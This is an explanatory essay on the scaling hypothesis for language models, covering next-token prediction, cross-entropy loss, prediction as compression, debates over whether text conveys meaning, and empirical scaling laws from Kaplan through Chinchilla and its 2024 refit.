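# The scaling hypothesis: does more data and compute teach a next-token predictor the structure of the world?

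## What is the scaling hypothesis?

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that a fairly simple neural network grows steadily more capable as its builders make it larger and train it on more data with more computing power, without anyone designing the new abilities by hand. Most of the debate concerns language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Under the hypothesis, a language model can keep improving its predictions only by learning more of what produced the text, starting with spelling and grammar and later including facts, causes and the steps of an argument.

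A few researchers held some version of this view for decades. It drew much wider attention in 2020, when OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen responded with *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the best-known statement of the idea. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), similarly writes that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of data.

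### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a symbol. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Compute Optimal Tokenization*. The method starts with single bytes or characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats the search and merge until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. OpenAI's tokenizer for its open gpt-oss models has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens.

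The model's prediction is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far (the context). After "She poured the", a model might put 20% on "tea", 15% on "wine", and so on down to tiny probabilities for words that make no sense there.

The network turns context into probabilities using adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. They start out random, and training adjusts them in a loop, which Greene (2026) describes in *Compression and Intelligence*. The model predicts the next token of a real text, and a formula scores how much probability it gave the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how to change each parameter slightly to make that token more probable. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label it, and the training data can be as large as the supply of text. To test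 whether a model has learned anything beyond the passages it saw, researchers score it on held-out data, which is text they kept out of training.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). There is a handy rule for it, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived for the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models. To process one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out the nudges costs about twice as much again, so the total is about six:

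compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The rule leaves out some of the compute used for attention over the context, but this amount is small when the model is wide and the context is short. The rule works well for GPT-3. Branwen gives that model's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Dividing this by six times the model's 175 billion parameters gives about 300 billion training tokens.

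Everything described so far is pretraining, which produces a base model that does little besides continue text. Post-training follows, and includes reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for results such as solved problems, working code and helpful answers. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model use it. The original scaling hypothesis is about pretraining, so it leaves out much of what makes a finished product strong. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) whose base models predict text equally well. Their scores on a general index of capability still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models.

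### Computing the loss

The score in the training loop is the cross-entropy loss, or simply the loss. The loss at each position in the text is the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, with the minus sign dropped. The loss for the whole text is the average over all positions. For example, a model might give the three tokens of a short passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9.

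| Token | Probability the model gave it | Cost in nats (−ln p) | Cost in bits (−log₂ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| Second | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| Third | 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.152 |
| Average | | 0.728 | 1.051 |

The loss is 0.728 nats per token. A nat is the unit of information based on the natural logarithm, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) converts nats into bits. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss in nats, here about 2.07, which means that on average the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens. Because the loss is the logarithm of the perplexity, some authors call it log-perplexity.

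The logarithm makes the loss large when the model gives the true next token a low probability. In the example, the second token alone accounts for almost two thirds of the total loss. Raising a probability from 0.9 to 0.99 would reduce the loss by less than 0.1 nats, while raising one from 0.01 to 0.1 would reduce it by 2.3. A model that gave the true next token a probability of zero would have an infinite loss, so it does better to give some probability to every token that might come next.

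The version in bits has a concrete meaning. If a sender and a receiver both have the model, the sender can transmit each token in about −log₂ p bits, so the three tokens above would take a little over 3 bits together. A better predictor is therefore also a better compressor. Greene tried this out on 1 MB of news articles from 2026 with models from the Qwen3 family, whose developer, Alibaba, had released them about a year earlier. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits for each byte of text. The smallest Qwen3 model in the test, with 0.6 billion parameters, needed 0.80, and one with 14 billion needed 0.60. (This doesn't count the size of the model itself, which dwarfs the articles. As a way of saving disk space it would be absurd.)

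### Why a perfect predictor still has a loss

In a hypothetical body of text, "She poured the" is followed by "tea" three times in four and by "coffee" one time in four, and nothing earlier in the text hints at which will come. A model with exactly these odds still has a loss of 0.288 nats when the next word is "tea" and 1.386 nats when it is "coffee". Its average loss is 0.562 nats, the lowest any model can achieve. This minimum is the entropy of the source, the uncertainty that remains when a predictor has the odds exactly right.

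A model that puts 50% on each word has a loss of 0.693 nats every time, 0.131 more than the lowest possible average. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the extra loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. A model that puts 99% on "tea" and 1% on "coffee" does much worse, with an average loss of 1.159 nats. It gives the more likely word the higher probability, but its loss is 4.6 nats whenever the word is "coffee".

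The same split holds in general. Write p for the true probability of each possible next token and q for the model's. Then the expected loss is

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln (p/q)

where the first term on the right is the entropy and the second is the KL divergence. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. So the loss of a perfect predictor equals the entropy, and that is above zero unless the context completely determines what comes next. Kaplan and colleagues accordingly expected their falling curves to flatten somewhere short of zero.

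This entropy floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor can't get below, depends on the context the predictor is given. If the model can also read the previous page, where the woman complains that tea keeps her awake, "coffee" becomes much easier to predict and the floor drops.

Both terms are known in the tea and coffee example because it stipulates the odds. Nobody knows the true odds behind real text, so researchers can measure only the sum of the two terms. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) estimated the split indirectly by fitting a curve to the losses of many models. They took the curve's constant term, the "irreducible loss", to be the entropy, and everything above it to be "reducible loss" that better models could remove. This gave sensible figures for small images, but for language even the data from GPT-3 were not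 enough for a meaningful estimate.

### Comparing losses across tokenizers

A model's loss per token depends on how much text each token holds. Limisiewicz and colleagues report that the byte-pair tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 averages 4.57 bytes of English per token, while SuperBPE, whose tokens can span several words, averages 6.16. If two models, one with each tokenizer, both need 0.8 bits per byte to encode the same text, the first has a loss of 2.53 nats per token and the second 3.42. The second model's loss is about a third higher, though both predict the text equally well.

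Vocabulary size distorts the loss even before a model has learned anything. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary has a loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. That is 10.8 nats with the 50,257 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues used, and 12.2 nats with the vocabulary of gpt-oss.

The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes or characters in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. This helps, but Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) showed in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* that the resulting score still depends on vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. Among untrained models on English web text, the score in bits per byte was best at a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Schaeffer and Koyejo also proved that no measure can at once be at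 its best only for the true probabilities, give identical predictions identical scores, and give all untrained models the same score.

This matters little when researchers compare models that share a tokenizer and a test set, but it matters a lot when they compare figures from different laboratories. Anthropic released its loss curve in December 2026, two weeks after OpenAI, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, since each company measures on its own data in its own units. Even the points on a single company's curve may not be comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that OpenAI's curve does not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

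### The strong and weak hypotheses

The background to the scaling hypothesis is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton argued that general methods that use increasingly cheap computation eventually outperform methods that build in human knowledge, and by a large margin. In chess, the program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that drew on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, learned networks replaced hand-made detectors of edges and shapes. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the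 researcher, but its benefits later plateau.

Sutton's lesson is a generalisation from history and is broader than the scaling hypothesis. Sutton recommends search as well as learning, and his lesson does not imply that predicting text is the right thing to learn. Someone could accept all of it and still think that the crucial learning method has yet to be invented.

Branwen split the researchers who believed in scale along roughly that line. Under the strong scaling hypothesis, once we have an architecture that scales, such as the Transformer, we can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. On this view a powerful network is a weak one scaled up, much as a human brain looks like a scaled-up primate brain. Under the weak scaling hypothesis, scale is necessary, but researchers must also find the right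 algorithms piece by piece, using large amounts of compute to search for them. Writing in 2020 as an outsider to both laboratories, Branwen attributed the weak view to DeepMind, which took much of its inspiration from neuroscience, and the strong one to OpenAI, which had staked the company on it. Branwen had once been highly sceptical but was swayed by GPT-3's ability to pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Nobody had built that ability in, and the smaller GPT-2 had shown little sign of it.

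Other writers use the labels "weak" and "strong" differently. In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) define the weak hypothesis as the claim that loss falls with compute along a particular kind of curve, and the strong hypothesis as the claim that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They consider the weak hypothesis testable but uninteresting, and the strong one important but untestable as it stands, because it doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when. Someone who holds the weak hypothesis in their sense believes in a well-measured regularity, whereas someone who holds it in Branwen's sense is a partial sceptic about scale.

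### Three claims that often run together

"Scaling works" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The most modest version of the scaling hypothesis is that loss falls predictably as parameters, data and compute grow. Kaplan and colleagues supported it with measurements in which some trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, while the sceptics whom Rushing and Gomez-Lavin describe expect the curve to flatten soon. This version doesn't predict how fast loss will fall over time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, so a straight-line forecast by date would have been badly wrong. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so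 it can't show whether the models departed from the expected relationship between loss and compute.

A bolder claim is that loss falls *because* the network learns structure, meaning the regularities in the process that produced the text. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, defended this in a 2023 interview, arguing that predicting the next token well enough means understanding the reality that produced it. Doubters, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin report, reply that the apparent breakthroughs are artefacts of flawed tests and that no amount of scale can make up for a crude way of learning. A falling loss curve is consistent with both views. Branwen raised the possibility that a model might use its growing capacity to learn surface patterns and literal facts without learning anything deeper, and its loss would still fall, at least for a while.

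The most ambitious claim is that the process could continue nearly to the entropy floor. Henighan and colleagues supported this in one narrow domain, finding that models with a billion parameters were nearly perfect predictors of web images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The argument for text is much more speculative. Branwen thought that models might come to predict text as well as people do, and that the last bits of improvement would demand the most intelligence. He also listed reasons this might fail, including that it could take more text than exists. Even a model that matched people would not reach the floor, since people are imperfect predictors themselves.

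The strong scaling hypothesis is about behaviour, while all three claims are about prediction, so it also needs an account of what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Branwen asked in 2020 what a further 30% fall in loss would add to GPT-3, and had no answer. Six years later, in a comment on OpenAI's chart that Mowshowitz quotes, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

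## Why would predicting text require learning what lies behind it?

The argument that a falling loss reflects learned structure starts with how people write. Writers rely on grammar, facts and a sense of cause and effect, all of which affect which words come next. A model that lacks some of this knowledge gives the true next token a lower probability than it could, which raises its loss. Training lowers the loss, and the simplest regularities give the quickest gains, but once the model has learned those, it can improve further only by learning harder ones. Branwen calls this argument the pretraining thesis in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

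Nobody has to choose which harder skills the model should learn, because a large body of text already contains an enormous number of different tasks. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on Language Models*, describes next-word prediction as "massively multi-task learning". Someone who knows grammar can tell that "In my free time, I like to" might continue with "code" but not with "banana". Predicting the next word in another sentence might require doing a sum or knowing the capital of a country.

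### What a model learns as its loss falls

Branwen sketches what a model that reads one character at a time would learn, and in what order. The figures are his rough estimates.

| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | Random bytes |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and the space | Gibberish made of letters and digits |
| 3–4 | Which words exist, punctuation, plurals | Correctly spelled nonsense |
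| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other | Jumbles of related words |
| About 2 | Some effects of word order | Sentences that start to make sense |
| 1–2 | Consistent pronouns, imitation of genres | A few sentences at a time that sound human |

The starting point is 8 bits because a byte has 256 possible values, and log₂ 256 is 8. Letter frequencies show up in every line of text, so the model learns them almost at once. Vocabulary takes longer because there are many thousands of words, and any one may be missing from a dozen samples in a row.

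The model next learns associations between words. If "Jefferson" has just appeared, "Washington" may be nearby, so the model can slightly raise the probability of a "W". If the "W" appears, the model can predict "ashington" with near certainty. Later, the model begins to use word order. In "Jefferson was President after Washington", the word "after" helps predict which name follows, although a model at this stage may also write the sentence with the names swapped. By now, each further tenth of a bit of improvement takes more training than the one before. Older models that only count short sequences of words start to fall behind at this stage because they can't reliably close a bracket or quotation mark that opened much earlier.

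### The last bits

Beyond this point, even a blatant error of understanding barely changes the average loss. Branwen's example is "Janelle ate some ice cream, because he likes sweet things like ice cream", where any reader would notice the "he". A model that has learned nothing about names and pronouns would give "he" and "she" a probability of 50% each, so it loses one bit when the next word is "she". A model that understands the sentence loses almost nothing. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. Learning the letter frequencies saved 3 bits per character, more than 200 times as much, and it did so throughout the text, whereas most sentences don't contain a pronoun that tests this.

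Other errors raise the average loss even less. A model might write that someone is alive and refer to the same person as dead ten sentences later, and Branwen estimates that such mistakes add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. But a model needs to keep track of a story to avoid them. It needs some grasp of cause and effect to predict that ice cream in a freezer will freeze, and some grasp of other minds to follow a dozen dinner guests who are all scheming against each other. Branwen put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that the gap between models and people consists of errors like these, so the last small improvements in prediction require the deepest understanding.

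He compares this to differences between people. Almost everyone can pick up a mug of tea without dropping it. People differ much more in how they handle rare and unfamiliar choices, and one bad decision among millions can send someone to prison. A small improvement in someone's average decision could therefore matter a great deal if it came in the decisions with serious consequences.

Ilya Sutskever gave a more extreme example in a March 2023 conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which Alan Thompson published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to name the culprit. The next word depends on clues from the whole book, so a reader who can predict it seems to have understood the plot. If there are ten equally likely suspects, guessing gives a loss of 3.3 bits, and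 solving the case removes nearly all of it. Averaged over a novel of 500,000 characters, that improvement is less than 0.00001 bits per character.

The example shows how much a single word can depend on, but there are easier ways to predict it. A model could learn that the culprit in such novels is rarely the most obvious suspect, or it could have seen a plot summary during training.

The claim that the last reductions in loss reflect the deepest learning has a similar problem. Learning a deep regularity may well lower the loss by only a tiny fraction of a bit, but the same is true of many shallow ones, like the birthdays of minor footballers or the in-jokes of a small internet forum. We can't tell from a drop of 0.01 bits per character alone which kind the model has learned.

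### Why predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argued that learning from human text does not limit a model to the abilities of the people who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than producing it. He imagined a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Its writer could pick 89 and 97, multiply them, and write "8633, 89, 97". A model that reads from left to right gets 8633 first and has to factor it to predict what follows. Factoring is easy for a number this small but extremely hard for large ones.

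Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writing up an experiment only has to report what happened, while a model would have to work out the result before reading it. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting which mistake a particular person will make takes a good deal of insight. An author may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict with a fixed number of computational steps per token. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress, who can play someone's blunders convincingly without being prone to them herself.

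Yudkowsky also called it "naked mathematical truth" that predicting text is harder than being a human. Some commenters on the essay objected that being human isn't capped at the level of an average person either, since smarter people do better at it, and that the same is true of chess and calculating the digits of pi. Defenders took the essay to claim only that the training objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability. That narrower claim is true, but it doesn't show how far any actual model will get.

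Sutskever made a bolder argument in his 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He suggested that if a model has learned how people's thoughts and feelings lead to what they write, it could work out what a far more insightful person would say, even if no such person exists. This might be true, but pretraining doesn't test it, because no such person wrote any of the training text.

### Prediction as compression

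The link between prediction and compression lets us state the argument mathematically. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains how a method called arithmetic coding can turn any predictor into a compressor. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the symbol that actually comes next, then divides that part in the same way, repeating until the text ends. Then it sends a short binary fraction that identifies the final interval. In the paper's example, "A" has a probability of 0.45, so a text that begins with "A" falls between 0 and 0.45. If "I" comes next, the interval shrinks to between 0.09 and 0.36.

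A symbol to which the model gave a high probability barely shrinks the interval, so it adds few bits to the message. The length of the whole message is almost exactly the model's total loss in bits. Anyone with a compressor can also use it as a predictor by treating the continuations that lengthen the compressed file least as the most probable. This is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training "a compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)".

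Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on kinds of data it had not trained on. It compressed small greyscale patches of photographs to 48.0% of their original size and recorded speech to 21.0%, according to the table of results (the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%). At best, the specialised image format PNG compressed the patches to 58.5%, and the audio format FLAC compressed the speech to 30.3%. Small models that had trained only on Wikipedia made the image data roughly twice as large.

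So training on a wide range of text gave Chinchilla some ability to pick up patterns in unfamiliar data. This doesn't show that Chinchilla could identify what was in the photographs. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, and a model that is good at detecting repetition can use that similarity without recognising any objects.

Compression also gives a way to tell learning apart from memorising, provided the size of the program is counted along with the compressed data. Otherwise, a program that contained the whole dataset could reproduce it from an empty message. By this measure, Chinchilla failed to compress the test datasets. Its parameters take up about 140 GB and each dataset was 1 GB, so the model and compressed data together came to about 14,000% of the original size.

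Greene describes a way around this, called prequential coding, that doesn't require sending the trained model. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text using the current network, the receiver decodes it, and both then train on that batch in exactly the same way before moving on to the next. The total number of bits is the sum of the losses on each batch before training on it, plus the length of a small program for the training procedure.

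This matters for the pretraining thesis because the network predicts each batch before training on it. If every batch is new, the network can't achieve a low total loss by memorising the answers. It has to find regularities in earlier text that carry over to later text, though these could still be regularities of spelling and style. The equivalence with compression holds for every predictor, including very poor ones, so it doesn't show that a language model has learned anything about the world.

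### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The strongest mathematical support for learning through prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal predictor in 1964. The predictor combines the outputs of every possible prediction program and gives each *n*-bit program a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so shorter programs count for more. As data come in, programs that predict badly lose influence.

Suppose the shortest of those programs that exactly matches the true source of the data is K bits long. The mixture then gives any sequence at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the source gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss over the sequence is at most K bits higher than that of a predictor that knew the source from the start. If K were 8 million bits (1 MB), the average excess would be at most 0.008 bits per character after a billion characters, and a thousandth of that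 after a trillion.

Solomonoff proved a related bound in 1978, which Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, gives for sequences of zeros and ones:

total expected squared error ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

The ideal predictor's error at each step is the difference between the probability it gives the next symbol and the true probability. Its total expected excess loss is the sum of the expected KL divergences, which is at most K bits, or K ln 2 nats, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the data. With two symbols, the squared error at each step is at most half the KL divergence in nats, so the total expected squared error is at most (K ln 2)/2, plus a constant.

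The total on the left is finite even though it covers infinitely many predictions, so the errors must shrink towards zero. If K is 1,000 bits, the total is at most about 347. The expected number of predictions that are off by 10 percentage points or more is then at most about 34,700, however long the sequence is.

The theorem shows that, in principle, a learner can arrive at the right probabilities for any source that a computer program could describe, just by predicting and without being told anything about the source. It also shows that simpler sources take less data. But the ideal predictor is uncomputable, because calculating its exact probabilities would require running every possible program, and no algorithm can determine in general which programs will finish.

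The bound might not guarantee much for human text, even if someone could run the predictor. Nobody knows the length of the shortest program that captures how people write, including the facts they draw on and their idiosyncrasies. If that program were as long as the training data, the theorem would allow large errors throughout. The theorem also covers only the probabilities assigned along the sequence that actually occurs, and two quite different programs can agree on that sequence while disagreeing about what would have happened otherwise.

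### From a perfect predictor to a trained one

A perfect predictor must, almost by definition, use everything that helps with prediction. Whether training gets a real network anywhere near that is an empirical question. Branwen called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but never found it convincing on its own. It felt to him like a magic trick, and he pointed out that computer science has plenty of algorithms that solve every problem in theory but would need a computer bigger than the universe.

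He had four specific doubts. There might not be enough text for subtle things like logical reasoning to stand out from the noise. The models might be far too small. The architecture might be unable to learn abstractions, in which case the loss would level off at a mediocre value however much anyone spent on training. Or the model might keep lowering its loss by learning more and more surface detail.

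The last of these worries deserves the most attention, because the loss weights every token equally and most tokens depend mainly on spelling, grammar, topic and stock phrases. The tiny averages in the pronoun example can be misleading, because a model that guesses at random at the word "she" still has a loss of one bit there, and training corrects that error as strongly as a one-bit error about a comma. But cases that require real understanding are rare and look different each time, so the model may need a huge amount of text to see enough of them.

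Branwen argues that training could get past surface detail because memorising eventually stops being useful. He thinks of a large network as containing many smaller models that compete to explain the data. Those that memorise examples or rely on superficial features learn fastest, and they are good enough for a small dataset. But as the data grows, memorising takes far more space. For example, a table of sums for every pair of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, and one for every pair below a million has a trillion, while the method for adding stays the same size. Given enough varied examples, the simplest way to predict the sums is to do the arithmetic.

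This is a plausible account of how prediction could lead to understanding, but it depends on the data. If a subject appears in only a few dozen sentences, memorising them will still be easier. Training must also be able to find the general method through many small adjustments, and the network must be able to carry it out in the steps available. Yudkowsky acknowledged that GPT was never going to factor the products of large primes, even though each product determines its factors.

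### Can text alone convey meaning?

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a different objection in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that would apply even to a very good predictor. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is brilliant at finding statistical patterns, and in time it learns to predict how one islander will reply. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place.

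The octopus handles small talk well, but one day the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between language and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only the language, so they conclude that a model trained only on text can't learn what the text means.

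The octopus argument is partly a prediction about behaviour, and on that point the octopus's problem looks like a shortage of data. Two islanders' messages might never mention how to fend off a bear, but the internet has survival guides, physics textbooks and countless stories about bears. Sutskever made a similar point about colour in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. Models trained only on text could still report that red is more like orange than like blue, because information about the visual world slowly makes its way into what people write. He thought of the difference between seeing and reading as an "exchange rate". A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and relies heavily on sight, while a model that reads trillions of words can make up for some of what it can't see. Today's chatbots can give sensible advice about bears, but many have also trained on images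 and human feedback, so they are not a clean test of text alone.

The other part is about what counts as meaning, and better predictions can't settle it. If understanding a word requires direct contact with the thing it refers to, a model that has only read text doesn't understand "bear", however good its advice. The usual reply is that the contact can be indirect. People who had seen bears wrote the text, and what they saw affected what they wrote, which is why Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world". Branwen asked how anyone could deny that a model understands if it predicts every possible string as well as a person does. Bender and Koller could answer that the human reader supplies the meaning.

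People also casually dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* replies that this confuses two levels of description, since at the level where a model predicts tokens, a person predicts sensations. The comparison is a fair answer to the word "just", but neither it nor the octopus thought experiment establishes what any particular model has learned. The scaling hypothesis depends on whether a model learns enough about how bears behave and what sticks can do to predict what happens next, and this can be tested.

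## How does loss fall with scale?

The claim that loss falls predictably with scale is the most modest one behind the scaling hypothesis and the easiest to test. Researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of data, measure the loss of each, and fit a curve. The curve is usually close to a power law, which means that each doubling of the data lowers the loss by the same percentage, such as 5%. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line whose slope is the exponent.

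The exponents are small. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the influence of scaling laws to how far the fitted line extends, because a laboratory can train cheap models, extrapolate from them, and predict the loss of a model it can afford to train only once.

### The first measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu (2017) found that error fell as a power law of the amount of training data in machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They divided each training set into subsets of increasing size, spanning two or three orders of magnitude, and looked for the model that did best on each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

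For models that predict the next word, the exponent was about 0.066, so halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. For models that predict the next character, it was about 0.094. Image classification improved much faster with more data, with an exponent of 0.35. Existing theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1, and Hestness and colleagues could not explain the gap. Two quite different language model designs had almost exactly the same exponent. A better design or training method lowered the loss at every amount of data but did not increase the exponent.

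Kaplan and colleagues turned to Transformers in 2020 and varied parameters and compute as well as data. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that only encode the vocabulary and positions, and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. When only one of the three quantities held the model back, the loss L followed

L ∝ N^(−0.076)  L ∝ D^(−0.095)  L ∝ C^(−0.050)

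where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute, divided as well as possible between the two. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by 6% and doubling the compute by 3%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrow one with 48.

These formulas predict that loss keeps falling toward zero, so they can't hold forever, and Kaplan and colleagues pointed out that they would contradict each other even sooner. They recommended using most additional compute for larger models and increasing the data slowly. With enough compute, the loss predicted by the compute formula would fall below the loss the data formula predicts for so little text. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and 1.7 nats per token, though the compute figure could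 be off by an order of magnitude in either direction. That much compute seemed a long way off in January 2020, but DeepMind trained a model with about 7,000 petaflop/s-days two years later.

### Adding a floor

Henighan and colleagues fitted a power law plus a constant:

L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

Here L∞ is the irreducible loss, C₀ sets the scale, and the power law describes only the reducible part. They trained Transformers on images, videos and computer-generated maths problems, and took the language results from GPT-3. The last column below is calculated from the exponents, because halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/α) times the compute.

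| Data | Irreducible loss (nats per token) | Exponent for compute | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 38 times |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 76 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 140 times |
| Maths problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 59 times |
| Language | None fitted | 0.048 | 1.9 million times |

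The same architecture and the same kind of curve worked for all of these, which suggests that power laws are not specific to English prose. The language figure looks far out of line with the others, partly because the language fit has no constant, so the last row gives the increase needed to halve the whole loss.

### Chinchilla

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) examines how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more text. The DeepMind team trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Kaplan's results implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow by about 3.2 times.

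Much of the disagreement came from the schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually reduce this rate gradually over a run. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every run, whatever its length. Partway through a long schedule, the learning rate is still high, and the model's loss is worse than if the schedule had been planned to end there. Measuring loss at such points therefore made short training look less effective than it was. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller.

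DeepMind tested the new recipe by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as training its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests and took less compute to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their losses in a formula that became the standard one:

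L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, though the fitted constant may not match the entropy of the text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, which would remain even after perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from training for a limited time on a limited sample. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. If either N or D stays fixed, its term stays the same however much the other grows.

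To find the best split of a compute budget, substitute D = C/(6N), using the rule that compute is about six times parameters times tokens. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to N to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, 1% more parameters would help exactly as much as 1% more data, so there is nothing to gain by shifting compute from one to the other. Solving for N and D gives

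N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))  D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

and putting these back into the two penalties shows that both shrink at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

The combined exponent is smaller than either α or β because each extra unit of compute has to pay for both parameters and data.

### The 2024 refit

The published values for this formula were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original paper's data points by reading the position and colour of each dot in a chart, then fitted the formula to them and got noticeably different values.

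| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E (nats per token) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Compute exponent, αβ/(α+β) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
| Compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88 times | 49 times |
| Best number of tokens per parameter for Chinchilla's compute | About 70 | About 20 |

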